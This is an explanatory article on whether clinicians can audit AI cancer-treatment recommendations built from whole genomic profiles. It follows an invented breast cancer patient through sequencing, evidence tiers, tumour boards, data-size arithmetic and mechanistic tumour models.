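# Can clinicians check AI treatment recommendations based on whole genomic profiles?

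## From a patient's sample to a treatment recommendation

Precision oncology means choosing a cancer treatment based on the molecular features of the patient's tumour as well as the organ where it began. Laboratories find most of these features by sequencing DNA, which means reading the order of its four chemical bases. The most common test is a panel, which covers a chosen set of genes, from a few dozen to about a thousand. Some hospitals now sequence the whole genome, usually from both the tumour and healthy tissue. A few also measure other molecular layers, such as gene activity in RNA, to produce a multi-omic profile.

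A whole genomic profile holds far more than a doctor can read. Committees of specialists do much of the interpreting, and developers have built AI systems that recommend a treatment from a profile. A doctor has to decide whether to trust the recommendation, and how far the doctor can check it first depends on the steps between the patient's sample and the recommendation.

### From tissue to a short list of variants

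The example here is an invented but ordinary patient, a 58-year-old woman with diabetes and breast cancer that has spread to her liver. The tumour is hormone receptor-positive (oestrogen helps it grow) and HER2-negative, and hormone treatment has stopped working. In November 2023, her oncologist orders whole-genome sequencing, which the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam does routinely. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* (van Putten, Snaebjornsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's patients from 2021 and 2022 and provides most of the figures that follow.

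A radiologist takes a few small pieces of the liver tumour, and a nurse draws blood as the healthy sample. A pathologist then examines a frozen slice of the tumour and marks where the tumour cells lie, so that healthy tissue can be removed. The laboratory wants at least 20% tumour cells. At 20%, a mutation on one of a tumour cell's two copies of a gene is present in only one in ten of the sample's copies. The Amsterdam laboratory reads each position of the tumour genome about 90 times, so about nine reads would show the mutation. If many fewer reads showed it, a real mutation would be hard to tell from a machine error. Sequencing produced a report for 89% of the samples that contained tumour cells. Another 90 samples contained none, so about 81% of all samples led to a report.

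The sequencing machine records light signals from short fragments of tagged DNA, and software turns the signals into bases. A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so reading the tumour's genome 90 times and the blood's 30 times produces about 370 billion bases for this patient. Next, alignment matches each fragment to the place it fits best in a standard reference genome. Variant calling then goes through the genome position by position and records where the patient's DNA differs from the reference.

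Anyone's blood shows four to five million such differences, nearly all of them inherited and harmless. Variants that appear in the tumour but not in the blood are somatic, meaning they arose in the tumour. The Amsterdam patients whose cancer type was known had a median of 3.3 somatic mutations per million bases, or about 10,000 across the genome. Many panel tests don't include a blood sample, so the laboratory has to guess which variants are inherited. *Clinical integration of germline findings from a tumor testing precision medicine program* (2025) describes a Toronto programme in which the laboratory flags a variant in a hereditary-cancer gene for follow-up if at least 20% of the tumour reads carry it. That threshold keeps 96.5% of the inherited variants and cuts the number of flags by about half.

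Annotation adds what is known about each variant: the gene it lies in, its likely effect on the protein, and whether databases of earlier tumours contain it. People then use software to help them interpret the variants, separating those that probably drive the cancer from those that do not. The role of many variants remains unclear, and laboratories call these variants of unknown significance. Usually only variants that experts class as pathogenic or likely pathogenic are considered in the search for a drug, according to *Molecular diagnostics tailoring personalized cancer therapy* (2023). The Amsterdam report covers about 500 genes, and patients had on average 1.3 actionable biomarkers, meaning findings that pointed towards or away from an available treatment.

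| Step | What is left, roughly |
|---|---|
| Sequencing of tumour and blood | 370 billion bases |
| Comparison with the reference genome | 4 to 5 million inherited variants |
| Tumour compared with blood | 10,000 somatic variants |
| Protein-coding DNA only | 100 somatic variants |
| Interpretation and match to a treatment | 1 or 2 actionable alterations |

The whole process took a median of six working days from the sample's arrival at the sequencing laboratory. A Korean hospital took 11 from taking the sample to issuing the report, according to *Clinical application of whole-genome sequencing of solid tumors for precision oncology* (2024).

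The patient's oncologist sees only the bottom row. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Molecular Biomarker Report* (2025) sets out a model report for laboratories. For each alteration, the model report lists the share of reads that carry it, a grade for the evidence and any matching drug, and it then gives the unclear variants and the limits of the test. The survey *Next-generation sequencing reporting practices among the Genomics Organization for Academic Laboratories (GOAL)* (July 2026) notes that real reports differ a great deal in format and criteria. No oncologist is going to repeat the comparison of four million variants, but they can check a good report for warning signs, such as a sample with few tumour cells or a mutation found in only a handful of reads.

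In Amsterdam, the blood sample also helped to reveal clinically relevant inherited variants in 6.5% of patients, about half of them previously unknown. Inherited variants can affect how fast the body breaks down certain drugs, and so the right dose. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Clinical Practice* list includes joint recommendations from 2023 on testing for such variants in two genes, *CYP3A4* and *CYP3A5*. When doctors suspect an inherited disease, genome sequencing may provide the diagnosis they need to choose a treatment. It provided a diagnosis for 3,538 people in Stockholm, 22.6% of those tested, according to *The genomic medicine center Karolinska 10-year report on genome sequencing for rare diseases* (2026).

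### What a whole genome adds to a panel

The patient's short list has two mutations, a common one in the gene *PIK3CA* and a damaging one in *PTEN*. Any large cancer panel covers both genes, so a panel would have worked as well for her.

She is not unusual in this. Van Putten and colleagues worked out what two widely used panels would have found in their 723 patients. A 50-gene panel would have found something actionable in 49% of them and a 523-gene panel in 70%, while the whole genome found something actionable in 73%. The difference between the larger panel and the whole genome was 22 patients. Half of them had gene fusions (two genes joined by a break in the DNA), and seven had a genome-wide pattern of damage that points to faulty DNA repair. In another 40 patients, the whole genome added to what the larger panel would have found. The simulation is based on which stretches of DNA each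 panel covers. A real panel might do somewhat worse because it can misread a gene it covers.

*Translational and clinical comparison of whole genome and transcriptome to panel sequencing* (Kerle, Gross and colleagues, 2025) tested the same thing directly, though on only 20 patients. The researchers re-sequenced tumour DNA and RNA that a German programme had already sequenced broadly, this time using a 523-gene panel and a smaller RNA panel. Broad sequencing led to a median of 3.5 treatment recommendations per patient, compared with 2.5 for the panel. About half of the recommendations from broad sequencing were the same as the panel's, and roughly a third relied on markers that the panel lacks. Most of these came from RNA, so much of the apparent advantage of whole-genome sequencing came from the RNA data. Ten patients received a recommended treatment, and the panel results supported eight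 of those treatments.

The extra recommendations also tend to be weaker. *Clinical benefit of additional whole-exome sequencing over panel sequencing* (2025) describes 38 patients at another German board who had both a panel of up to 203 genes and exome sequencing, which reads nearly all protein-coding DNA. Seven of the 16 recommendations that came from the exome alone had clinical evidence or a feasible trial behind them, compared with 22 of the other 29.

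With more data, clinicians therefore have more to check, and the material is less familiar. In the first analysis by Kerle and colleagues, broad sequencing led to 68 recommendations based on 176 markers, while the panel led to 51 based on 75. When the team reanalysed the same broad sequencing data in 2023, with updated software and medical knowledge, they got 61 recommendations based on 124 markers.

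### How strong is the link between a mutation and a drug?

An alteration is actionable when some evidence supports a particular treatment for it. That evidence may range from a large randomised trial to an experiment on cultured cells, so several bodies publish grades, called evidence tiers, to show how strong it is.

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) ranks matches between tumour alterations and drugs on a six-tier scale called *ESCAT*. A match reaches tier I when clinical trials link it to better outcomes, and access to the drug should then be standard care. In tier II, the drug has shown activity against tumours with the alteration, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Tier III matches rely on evidence from other cancers or similar alterations. Tier IV matches are supported only by laboratory data or computer predictions and justify at most an early trial. Tier V is for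 drugs that shrink tumours without a meaningful benefit to patients, and tier X is for findings that doctors should ignore.

The patient's *PIK3CA* mutation is easy to classify. *Recommendations for the use of next-generation sequencing (NGS) for patients with advanced cancer* (Mosele, Westphalen and colleagues, 2024) puts it in tier IA, the top grade, for her type of breast cancer, based on a randomised trial of a drug that blocks the mutated protein.

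*PTEN* is a harder case. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York grade mutations by hand for a database called OncoKB, as MSK's *A Milestone for Precision Oncology* describes. The grades run from Level 1, for markers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises, to Level 4, where the evidence is mainly biological. When the patient's report arrives in November 2023, *PTEN* mutations in breast cancer are at Level 4, linked to two experimental drugs. OncoKB's *Data Release v4.12* (2023) moves them straight to Level 1 on 6 December, because the FDA has approved the drug capivasertib together with the hormone treatment fulvestrant.

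Six months later, the ESMO experts still could not agree whether *PTEN* belonged in tier I or II. Capivasertib had slowed the disease in its randomised trial, with a hazard ratio of 0.60 (at any given time, patients taking it were progressing or dying at 60% of the rate of the other patients). But few patients in the trial had *PTEN* mutations, and the experts suspected that most of the benefit came from those with *PIK3CA* mutations. A system that labelled the *PTEN* match "Level 1" in 2024 would therefore have been correct, but its user would not have learned from the label that the experts disagreed.

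The same label can also mean different things on different scales. Three American professional societies (AMP, ASCO and CAP) published a third scale in 2017, with tiers from I (strong clinical significance) to IV (benign) and evidence levels from A to D. The *PIK3CA* mutation is tier I, level A on this scale. A match supported only by laboratory data can be tier II, level D, whereas tier II in ESCAT means that patients' tumours have responded. A reader who mistakes an AMP/ASCO/CAP tier II for an ESCAT tier II may therefore badly overrate a drug.

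A top grade also does not mean that a drug helps patients live longer. Mosele and colleagues moved a *KRAS* mutation in lung cancer to tier IA because a drug delayed progression compared with chemotherapy (hazard ratio 0.66), although the death rate was about the same (hazard ratio 1.01). Of the 273 different alterations in *Next-generation sequencing-based evaluation of the actionable landscape of genomic alterations in solid tumors* (2024), only 19.4% were in tier I for at least one type of cancer, and more than half were in tier IV or below.

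### What a molecular tumour board does

In many hospitals the short list now goes to a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists that turns the profile into a recommendation. *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* (Russo, Giacobini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of such boards. Most boards had ten members or fewer, typically oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and bioinformaticians, and most often met weekly in the studies that gave a schedule. Boards used the ESCAT scale most often, in 31 studies, while 37 studies named no scale. Only five studies involved whole-genome sequencing, so most of the evidence on boards comes from patients profiled with smaller tests.

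The board considers the patient's history, scans and earlier treatments alongside the alterations. *Molecular Tumor Board-Guided Targeted Treatments for Biliary Tract Cancers in a Publicly Funded Healthcare System* (2025) describes a Canadian board for bile-duct cancers that works from whole genomes and RNA. That board prefers a drug that regulators have approved for the patient's situation, then a clinical trial, then an approved drug outside its licensed use. Following that order, the breast cancer patient's board would start with the *PIK3CA* drug. But drugs of this class raise blood sugar, and she has diabetes. The board would also need to consider whether her *PTEN* mutation might make the drug less effective, because *PTEN* acts in the same growth pathway as *PIK3CA*.

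The board's recommendation is advisory. At the University Hospital Zurich, for instance, the treating physician and the patient make the final decision (*Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer*, 2025).

### Three kinds of AI system

An AI system can take over part of the board's work in roughly three ways, and some products combine them.

The first kind looks up published evidence and summarises it. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly work this way when they are used to recommend treatments. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0 to generate molecular tumor board recommendations* (2025), doctors in Augsburg gave an older version of ChatGPT 20 real cases from their board. They chose cases from the summer of 2021 because the model's training data ended that September. They also left out the patients' ages and other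 illnesses, reasoning that the choice of treatment depended mainly on tumour biology and earlier treatment. A system with those inputs could not have taken the breast cancer patient's diabetes into account.

The second kind learns from the profiles and outcomes of many past patients which combinations of features went with a good response to a drug. A similar algorithm, CUPPA, is already in routine use in Amsterdam. It predicts from the genome which organ a cancer came from. It doesn't recommend a drug, but the diagnosis often determines the drug. Among 123 patients whose cancer had no known origin, CUPPA gave a prediction with a confidence of at least 0.80 for 60. For another 17, its prediction was less certain, and doctors reached a diagnosis by combining it with scans and other findings.

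The third kind simulates the tumour using equations that describe how proteins in a cell switch one another on and off. The developer adjusts the equations to match the patient's mutations, adds the effect of a drug, and computes whether the simulated cells stop dividing.

### Four things a clinician could check

Auditing a recommendation means examining four things: the data that went in, the evidence the system cites, its reasoning for this patient, and its results in earlier patients. The FDA's advice to developers in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers mostly the same things. If each kind of system recommended the *PIK3CA* drug for the breast cancer patient, her oncologist could in principle check the following.

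| | Looks up evidence | Learned from past patients | Simulates the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Both mutations and the history, against the laboratory report | Sample quality, but hardly thousands of separate gene values | The mutations, but not reaction rates measured in other people's cells |
| Cited evidence | The drug's trial: does it exist, and did it enrol patients like her? | No trial to open, only a description of the training patients | The experiments behind the equations |
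| Reasoning for this patient | A written argument, which should mention diabetes and *PTEN* | At best a score for each feature's contribution | The simulated steps from mutation to drug effect |
| Record of results | Errors and outcomes in earlier cases | Accuracy in patients it did not learn from | Predictions compared with real responses |

The first column looks the best because the oncologist can check the recommendation without knowing how the language model arrived at it, which may have little to do with the model's written argument. If the trial is real, the patient would have qualified for it, and nothing in her history is a reason to avoid the drug, then the recommendation is supported by evidence that does not depend on the model. However, the oncologist cannot tell from a list of sound citations whether the model left out a better trial.

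A system that learned from past patients is attractive because it may be right for reasons nobody has published, but this also means clinicians may have no outside evidence to check its recommendation against. Explanation methods can score each gene, but the scores describe the model and may not reflect how the tumour behaves. Clinicians are left with the system's track record, which takes many patients to build up and shows only how often the system is right, not whether it is right about a particular patient. Simulations are easier to follow but have a similar weakness, because even when clinicians can inspect every equation, the tumour can escape treatment through a pathway the equations leave out.

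An oncologist overrides the recommendation by deciding against it. It is not an override if the patient is too ill for the drug by the time it arrives, or if the trial has closed. An override can also be a mistake, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of how well clinicians are checking.

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. FDA distinguishes between errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. The oncologist commits the first kind if he prescribes the *PIK3CA* drug because the system ranked it first, without thinking about the patient's blood sugar. The second kind can happen if the oncologist consults the system in January but its copy of OncoKB dates from November 2023. The system will not list capivasertib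 as a match for *PTEN*, so the oncologist may not consider it.

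## How much data an AI system would need

An AI system that learns from past patients could help most where nobody has run a trial. The breast cancer patient, with mutations in both *PIK3CA* and *PTEN*, is close to such a case. To advise her, the system would need records of many earlier patients with similar tumours, some who took the *PIK3CA* drug and some who took something else. Few such records exist, and collecting more would not be enough, because doctors chose which patients got the drug for reasons that often affect how patients do.

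### What the system has to predict

Suppose the choice is between drugs A and B. Write Y(A) for the outcome a patient would have on A, Y(B) for the outcome on B, and x for everything the doctor knows before treatment, including the molecular profile. What matters for the choice is the difference in expected outcome:

τ(x) = E[Y(A) | X = x] − E[Y(B) | X = x]

E[Y(A) | X = x] is the average outcome if every patient with profile x took A. If Y is the number of months without progression and τ(x) is 3, these patients would average three more months without progression on A than on B.

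No hospital record contains this difference, because each patient takes either A or B, and no one sees how that patient would have done on the other. Developers could check CUPPA, which predicts where a cancer began, against diagnoses that doctors had already made. They can't check treatment recommendations this way because no record shows which treatment would have been better for each patient.

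A model can also predict outcomes well without helping to choose a drug. A prognostic marker predicts how a patient will do, whereas a predictive marker predicts whether one treatment will help more than another. The figures in this invented example are the share of patients alive after a year.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Gain from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic marker present | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
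| Prognostic marker absent | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Predictive marker present | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Predictive marker absent | 50% | 50% | None |

Patients with the prognostic marker do much worse, but drug A helps them as much as it helps patients without it, so testing for the marker would not change anyone's treatment. Testing for the predictive marker would change treatment, because only patients who carry that marker benefit from drug A.

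Sosinsky, Ambrose and colleagues (2024), in *Insights for precision oncology from the integration of genomic and clinical data*, linked the whole genomes of 13,880 tumours from England's 100,000 Genomes Project to treatment and death records. Among patients who had platinum chemotherapy, those whose tumours showed a genome-wide pattern of faulty DNA repair died at about a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.37). Platinum may work better against such tumours, or these patients may live longer on any treatment. Everyone in the comparison had platinum, so a study would also need patients on another drug to tell these explanations apart.

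*Automated real-world data integration improves cancer outcome prediction* (Jee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison, using MSK-CHORD, a dataset of 24,950 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Among lung cancer patients who took immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour, those with a mutation in the gene *SETD2* went longer before death or their next treatment than those without it (hazard ratio 0.5). Among patients on chemotherapy or targeted drugs, the mutation made no clear difference. A predictive marker should show this pattern, and the immunotherapy result was in the same direction in two other groups of patients.

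### Why doctors' choices distort the record

A drug that does nothing can appear to save lives if doctors give it mostly to fitter patients. In a hypothetical group, 70 of 100 fit patients and 30 of 100 frail patients survive the year, with or without the drug. Doctors worry about side effects, so they give it to 80 of the fit patients and only 20 of the frail ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 62 survive, compared with 38 of the 100 untreated. The drug seems to save 24 lives per 100 patients, and training a system on a million such records would make that wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

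This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Researchers can address it by comparing patients who were equally fit, but only if someone recorded their fitness. MSK-CHORD leaves out patients' symptoms and other illnesses, so it would not include the breast cancer patient's diabetes. Jee and colleagues describe such information as often crucial to doctors' decisions.

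Treatment can also make a marker look more important than it is. Lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD lived longer if their tumours had an *EGFR* mutation. When the researchers took treatment into account, longer survival was associated with receiving a targeted drug, not with the mutation itself. Similarly, van Putten and colleagues found longer survival after biomarker-informed treatment, but the patients who received it may have been fitter to begin with.

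Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign drugs at random. But they are slow and expensive, so developers use hospital records instead.

### The arithmetic of rare alterations

If an alteration occurs in 1% of patients, a developer would need 400 / 0.01 = 40,000 profiled patients to compare 200 carriers who took a drug with 200 who did not. If half of carriers survive a year without the drug, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 64% with it, but would often miss a smaller benefit.

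Even 40,000 profiles is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that half of all carriers took the drug. If only one in ten did, finding 200 treated carriers would take 200,000 profiles.

Common alterations require data from far fewer patients. *PIK3CA* mutations occurred in 42% of the breast tumours that Sosinsky and colleagues studied, so about 950 breast cancer patients would supply 400 carriers. Combinations of alterations, which are a large part of the reason for giving a machine the whole profile, require many more patients. Two independent alterations that each occur in 1% of patients occur together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of patients, so finding 400 people with both would take 400 / 0.0001 = 4 million profiles.

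These figures also assume that the developer already knows which alteration to look at. A developer who doesn't might test each of about 20,000 genes against 50 drugs, which makes a million comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 50,000 of them would look significant even if no gene affected the response to any drug. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 1,000,000, or one in 20 million. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect then takes about five times as many patients per comparison, or roughly 200,000 instead of 40,000. Testing every pair of genes against the same drugs makes 10 billion comparisons and would need about 30 million patients.

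Researchers often use less strict corrections that tolerate a few false findings, but these also require many patients. Jee and colleagues used one to look for mutations associated with more aggressive-looking prostate cancer. They found no reliable links in 561 patients but several in 3,211, including links to *TP53*, *PTEN* and *BRCA2*.

Machine-learning models usually use all the features together instead of testing them one by one, but that doesn't solve the shortage of patient data. A simple model might multiply each of 20,000 gene-activity values by a weight and add up the results. Records from 1,000 patients give 1,000 equations for 20,000 unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit those patients perfectly. Most would make poor predictions for new patients. Developers address this by penalising large weights or dropping features, which amounts to assuming that most genes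 matter little.

### What the existing datasets lack

The 100,000 Genomes Project has whole genomes and good links to national health records, but few of its patients took the relevant drugs. Surgery provided 94.5% of the samples, and only 11.9% of the patients had stage 4 cancer. In the analysis by Sosinsky and colleagues, only 764 patients had immunotherapy. Of these, 14 had tumours with faulty mismatch repair, an established reason to give immunotherapy, which was too few for the researchers to draw a conclusion. The cohort's data also come only from DNA.

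The Dutch Hartwig database, which concentrates on metastatic cancer, holds 4,784 samples, according to Sosinsky and colleagues. *Routine whole genome sequencing based cancer diagnostics* (Cuppen, 2025) reports that it includes treatment data, and matching RNA for about 60% of samples. The Netherlands was then sequencing about 1,100 patients a year. If all of them joined the database, it would take another 32 years to reach 40,000 samples. Sequencing may speed up, because in June 2025 the Dutch authorities approved reimbursement for every patient well enough to be treated. The samples come from three clinical studies, according to Hartwig Medical Foundation's *Data access request methods*. One of them, DRUP, gives patients licensed drugs outside their usual use when the profile suggests a match, so it supplies treated carriers but few untreated ones.

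Cohorts with both a whole genome and RNA for each patient are even smaller. The Canadian programme described in *Whole genome and transcriptome analysis enhances precision cancer treatment options* had 570 patients, so an alteration found in 1% of patients would appear in about six of them.

Gene panels provide data on many more patients. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) runs GENIE, a registry that pools sequencing results from cancer centres and had reached 227,696 patients by January 2026, according to cBioPortal's *Genie News* (2026). But most of its records contain little information about treatment. *Proteo-genomics-guided interpretation of somatic mutations in cancer genomes* used a part of GENIE with detailed treatment responses, which covered 716 breast, 1,125 lung and 965 colorectal cancer patients. An alteration found in 1% of these patients would occur in about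 28 of them.

GENIE's patients are also mostly white. AACR's *Project GENIE* (2025) reports 24,358 non-white patients among the 211,526 in the previous release, or 11.5%. About 240 of them would carry an alteration found in 1% of patients, and they would be spread across several ancestries and more than 100 types of cancer. A system trained on GENIE would have to assume that what holds for white patients holds for everyone else. That assumption is reasonable if response depends only on the tumour's mutation, but less so if inherited variants affect how the body handles the drug. The input data can also be less accurate for patients of non-European descent. A laboratory without a patient's blood sample may mistake a harmless inherited variant for a tumour mutation if the variant is missing from reference databases, which cover people of European descent best.

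*Implementation Benchmark of Tumor-Agnostic Eligibility Signals Across Routine Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Platforms* (Kajiura, Nakamura and Hayashi, 2026) analyzed 97,343 profiled cases from Japan's national database, C-CAT. About 14.4% had a marker that can qualify a patient for an approved drug wherever the cancer began. C-CAT records drug regimens, side effects and outcomes, but doctors test only patients who have finished standard chemotherapy or soon will (*Nationwide Genomic Data Analysis of Japanese Prostate Cancer Patients From C‐CAT Database*). An AI system could therefore learn little from C-CAT about which treatment to give first, and the database leaves out patients who died or recovered before they could be tested.

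C-CAT also pools results from different tests. *Multi-Cancer Genome Profiling for Neurotrophic Tropomyosin Receptor Kinase (NTRK) Fusion Genes* lists panels that cover between 114 and 737 genes. Only 2,926 of its 88,688 cases had the 737-gene test, so if only this test covers a gene, about a thirtieth of the cases have data on it.

ESMO's *Leveraging extensive real-world data to systematically identify mutations that predict the outcomes* describes a study of 40,903 patients, close to the 40,000 in the calculation above. The patients had eight types of cancer and came from about 280 clinics, and their data came from a commercial American database, Flatiron Health–Foundation Medicine. The researchers also examined how pairs of mutations affect the results of targeted drugs. Two independent alterations that each occur in 1% of patients would occur together in only about four of these patients,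 so this kind of analysis can work only for much more common pairs.

MSK-CHORD shows how adding patients with detailed records can make a result more certain. Jee and colleagues trained language models on hand-labelled records from 3,202 patients, then used them to extract facts from the notes and scan reports of nearly eight times as many. The hand-labelled data included 29 lung cancer patients who had taken immunotherapy and been tested for PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. PD-L1-positive patients seemed to live longer (hazard ratio 0.58), but the result could have been chance. The automated labels raised the number of patients to 754, and the hazard ratio was 0.64 with little uncertainty. Some of these labels are wrong, however, and when the software recorded that a lung cancer patient had received earlier treatment elsewhere, it was right 78% of the time.

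| Dataset | Size | Carriers of a 1% alteration | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian genome and RNA cohort | 570 patients | 6 | Very small |
| Hartwig | 4,784 samples | 48 | Small; RNA for about 60% |
| 100,000 Genomes | 13,880 tumours | 139 | No RNA; few advanced cancers |
| MSK-CHORD | 24,950 patients | 250 | Panel only; no other illnesses or symptoms; mostly one region |
| Flatiron–Foundation | 40,903 patients | 409 | Panel only; eight cancers |
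| C-CAT | 97,343 cases | 973 | Panels only; late testing |
| GENIE | 227,696 patients | 2,277 | Mostly panels; little on treatment; few non-white patients |

Only the last three reach 400 carriers, and none of those three is a collection of whole genomes. The carriers would also have different cancers, and many would never have taken the drug.

### Does a broader profile change the advice?

A developer with a fixed budget could buy panels for many patients or whole genomes and RNA for fewer. In the 20-patient comparison by Kerle and colleagues, the panel would have missed only two of the ten treatments that patients went on to receive. Both were pazopanib, which blocks several growth receptors, and doctors chose it mainly because the tumours had high RNA levels for such receptors. The RNA data therefore changed some patients' treatment, but whether this helped them is unknown because the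 study compared recommendations, not patient outcomes. The researchers also picked patients with a wide variety of alterations, so the extra data might change less for typical patients.

The study also suggests caution in training a system to copy expert recommendations. Of the panel's 51 recommendations, 23 relied on markers also present in the reanalysed broad data, but the doctors who read the broad data had not used them. The researchers suggest that those doctors had more targets to choose from and preferred others. In two patients with an *NF1* mutation, doctors first recommended one class of drug based on the mutation. Another doctor who assessed the panel data 43 and 59 months later recommended a different class, mostly because of new trial results.

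The sequencing results also varied between tests. A *BRCA2* mutation appeared in 20% of the reads in the original sequencing but in 4.9% of the panel's, although both tests used DNA from the same sample. The panel's cut-off was 5%, so its software discarded the mutation. An AI system trained on the recommendations would learn some of this noise. Training it on patients' outcomes would avoid copying the doctors, but would again require large numbers of patients.

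### Doing more with fewer patients

Biologists already know that most genes have little to do with most cancers, and developers can build this knowledge into an AI system. *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes* found 330 genes whose mutations probably help tumours grow. Testing those genes against 50 drugs takes 16,500 comparisons, compared with a million for all genes. For an alteration found in 1% of patients, this reduces the number of patients needed only from about 200,000 to about 155,000, because the alteration is still just as rare.

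Grouping genes reduces the number of profiles needed by far more. Suppose ten genes are each altered in a different 1% of patients, and all ten alterations disable the same repair process. Grouped together, they form a single marker found in 10% of patients, and the basic comparison needs 4,000 profiles instead of 40,000. Genome-wide scores similarly combine thousands of mutations into one number. Sosinsky and colleagues ran two algorithms for detecting faulty DNA repair on their tumours, and the two agreed 99.2% of the time. *Clinical benefit of additional whole-exome sequencing over panel sequencing* reports seven well-supported recommendations that came only from exome data, three of them based on such scores.

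Filtering for driver genes and grouping genes can both discard important information. Between 5% and 10% of the 100,000 Genomes participants had variants in *DPYD* that can make a common type of chemotherapy toxic. A filter for driver genes could remove *DPYD* because the gene affects how the body handles the drug and does not drive the tumour. Grouping assumes that the genes in a group behave alike. *PIK3CA* and *PTEN* act in the same growth pathway, but the ESMO experts suspected that capivasertib mostly helped patients with *PIK3CA* mutations. Digital twins, which simulate an individual patient's tumour, rely even more on prior knowledge, so any errors in that knowledge carry over into the simulation.

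Pretraining can use genomic profiles from patients whose treatments and outcomes are unknown. A model might first learn which alterations tend to occur together in GENIE's 227,696 patients and reduce each profile to 50 numbers. The developer then needs patients with known outcomes only to learn how those 50 numbers relate to treatment response. This works if the patterns that distinguish tumours from one another also determine how they respond to drugs. A mutation found in 1% of patients contributes little to the overall patterns, so the 50 numbers may not capture it, even if a drug targets it.

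Pretraining does not always beat simpler methods, at least on text. Jee and colleagues further trained a language model, already pretrained on clinical text, to predict from scan reports which patients would die within six months. In advanced colorectal cancer, the model predicted survival better than a list of the organs the cancer had reached, but in the other four cancers it did no better. Adding its score to the main survival model did not improve that model.

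Laboratory drug screens avoid the problem of the missing outcome. Researchers can grow large numbers of nearly identical cells from one tumour, divide them between dishes and add a different drug to each. They then see what both A and B do to the same cancer, and no doctor's judgement influences which cells get which drug. But the screens assume that cells in a dish respond as a tumour in a patient would, which is a large assumption because the dish has no immune system, blood supply or liver to break down the drug.

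That assumption is hard to test on patients. *Multi-omic integration identifies broad drug resistance mechanisms* identified six genes that were frequently mutated in drug-resistant cells. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of data from more than 11,000 patients, having an alteration in at least one of the six was associated with shorter survival. This doesn't show that the alterations make any particular drug fail. To test that, researchers would have to compare patients with these alterations who took the drug with similar patients who took something else.

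## What can be read from the models that predict treatment response

A model with known biology built in usually needs data from fewer patients, and doctors can interpret more of it. Models range from the easiest to interpret, in which researchers specify every cause and effect, to the hardest, in which a computer finds patterns in raw DNA that people then try to explain.

### A hand-drawn map of one cancer

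Triple-negative breast cancer lacks the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs act on. Jasmin Fisher's group at University College London (UCL) built a model of it from 191 research papers, without training a computer on patients' records. The model, which Ralls describes in *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments*, is a map of 142 nodes joined by 379 arrows. Each node is a gene, a protein or a process such as cell division, and it can be off, low or fully on. Each arrow shows that one node switches another on or off. Two final nodes show whether the cancer cells die and whether they keep multiplying.

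A computer can run such a map. *Heterogeneity of Myc expression in breast cancer exposes pharmacological vulnerabilities* describes an earlier breast cancer model of this type, built from published data and run in a program called BioModelAnalyzer. Each node has a target level that depends on the nodes pointing to it. The program moves each node's level towards its target one step at a time, usually until the levels stop changing.

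To simulate a patient whose tumour has a disabled *BRCA1* gene, the UCL team fixed the *BRCA1* node at zero. They also entered the tumour's other mutations and any missing or duplicated genes, then applied the treatment that the patient had received. How the loss of BRCA1 affects treatment is well known. Cells need BRCA1 to repair breaks through both strands of DNA, which chemotherapy can cause. The drug olaparib leads to more of these breaks because it blocks PARP, a protein that helps mend smaller ones. Some of the smaller breaks then spread to both strands when the cell copies its DNA. Without BRCA1, the damage builds up until the cell dies.

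A small network with invented rules shows the same thing through arithmetic. In this network, chemotherapy causes 2 units of damage, repair is the average of the BRCA1 and PARP levels, and cell death is 2 minus repair.

| Tumour and treatment | BRCA1 | PARP | Repair | Cell death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working *BRCA1*, chemotherapy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Working *BRCA1*, chemotherapy and olaparib | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
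| Disabled *BRCA1*, chemotherapy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Disabled *BRCA1*, chemotherapy and olaparib | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The UCL model has many more steps, but a doctor can follow them in the same way and question each one. The doctor could ask the laboratory whether the mutation disables *BRCA1* and whether the tumour has also lost its second, healthy copy, because a BRCA1 level of zero is correct only if both are true. Missing arrows can also cause errors. Tumours without BRCA1 can regain some ability to repair DNA by losing another protein, 53BP1, so a map without that link could predict cell death in a tumour that would survive.

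Before simulating any patients, the team tuned the model until it matched all 160 laboratory findings taken from another 33 papers, so that match is weak evidence that the model works on new data. A better test came from 31 patients in PARTNER, a Cambridge trial of chemotherapy before surgery, with or without olaparib. For 23 of them (74%), the model correctly predicted whether the cancer would disappear completely. It was right for 10 of the 14 patients whose cancer disappeared and 13 of the 17 whose cancer did not. Predicting an incomplete response for every patient would have been right for 17 of the 31 (55%). With so few patients, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

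The team then looked for drugs that might have helped the 13 patients whose incomplete response the model had predicted. They switched off each gene in the map in turn and found at least one promising target for 12 of the 13. For ten patients, the model predicted that one or two extra drugs would have made the cancer disappear. Blocking ATM, another repair protein, was enough in seven of the simulations. But none of these patients received the suggested drugs on the model's advice, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right. The search also left out the patients whose response the model had got wrong, and a doctor can't tell in advance whether the model will be wrong about a new patient.

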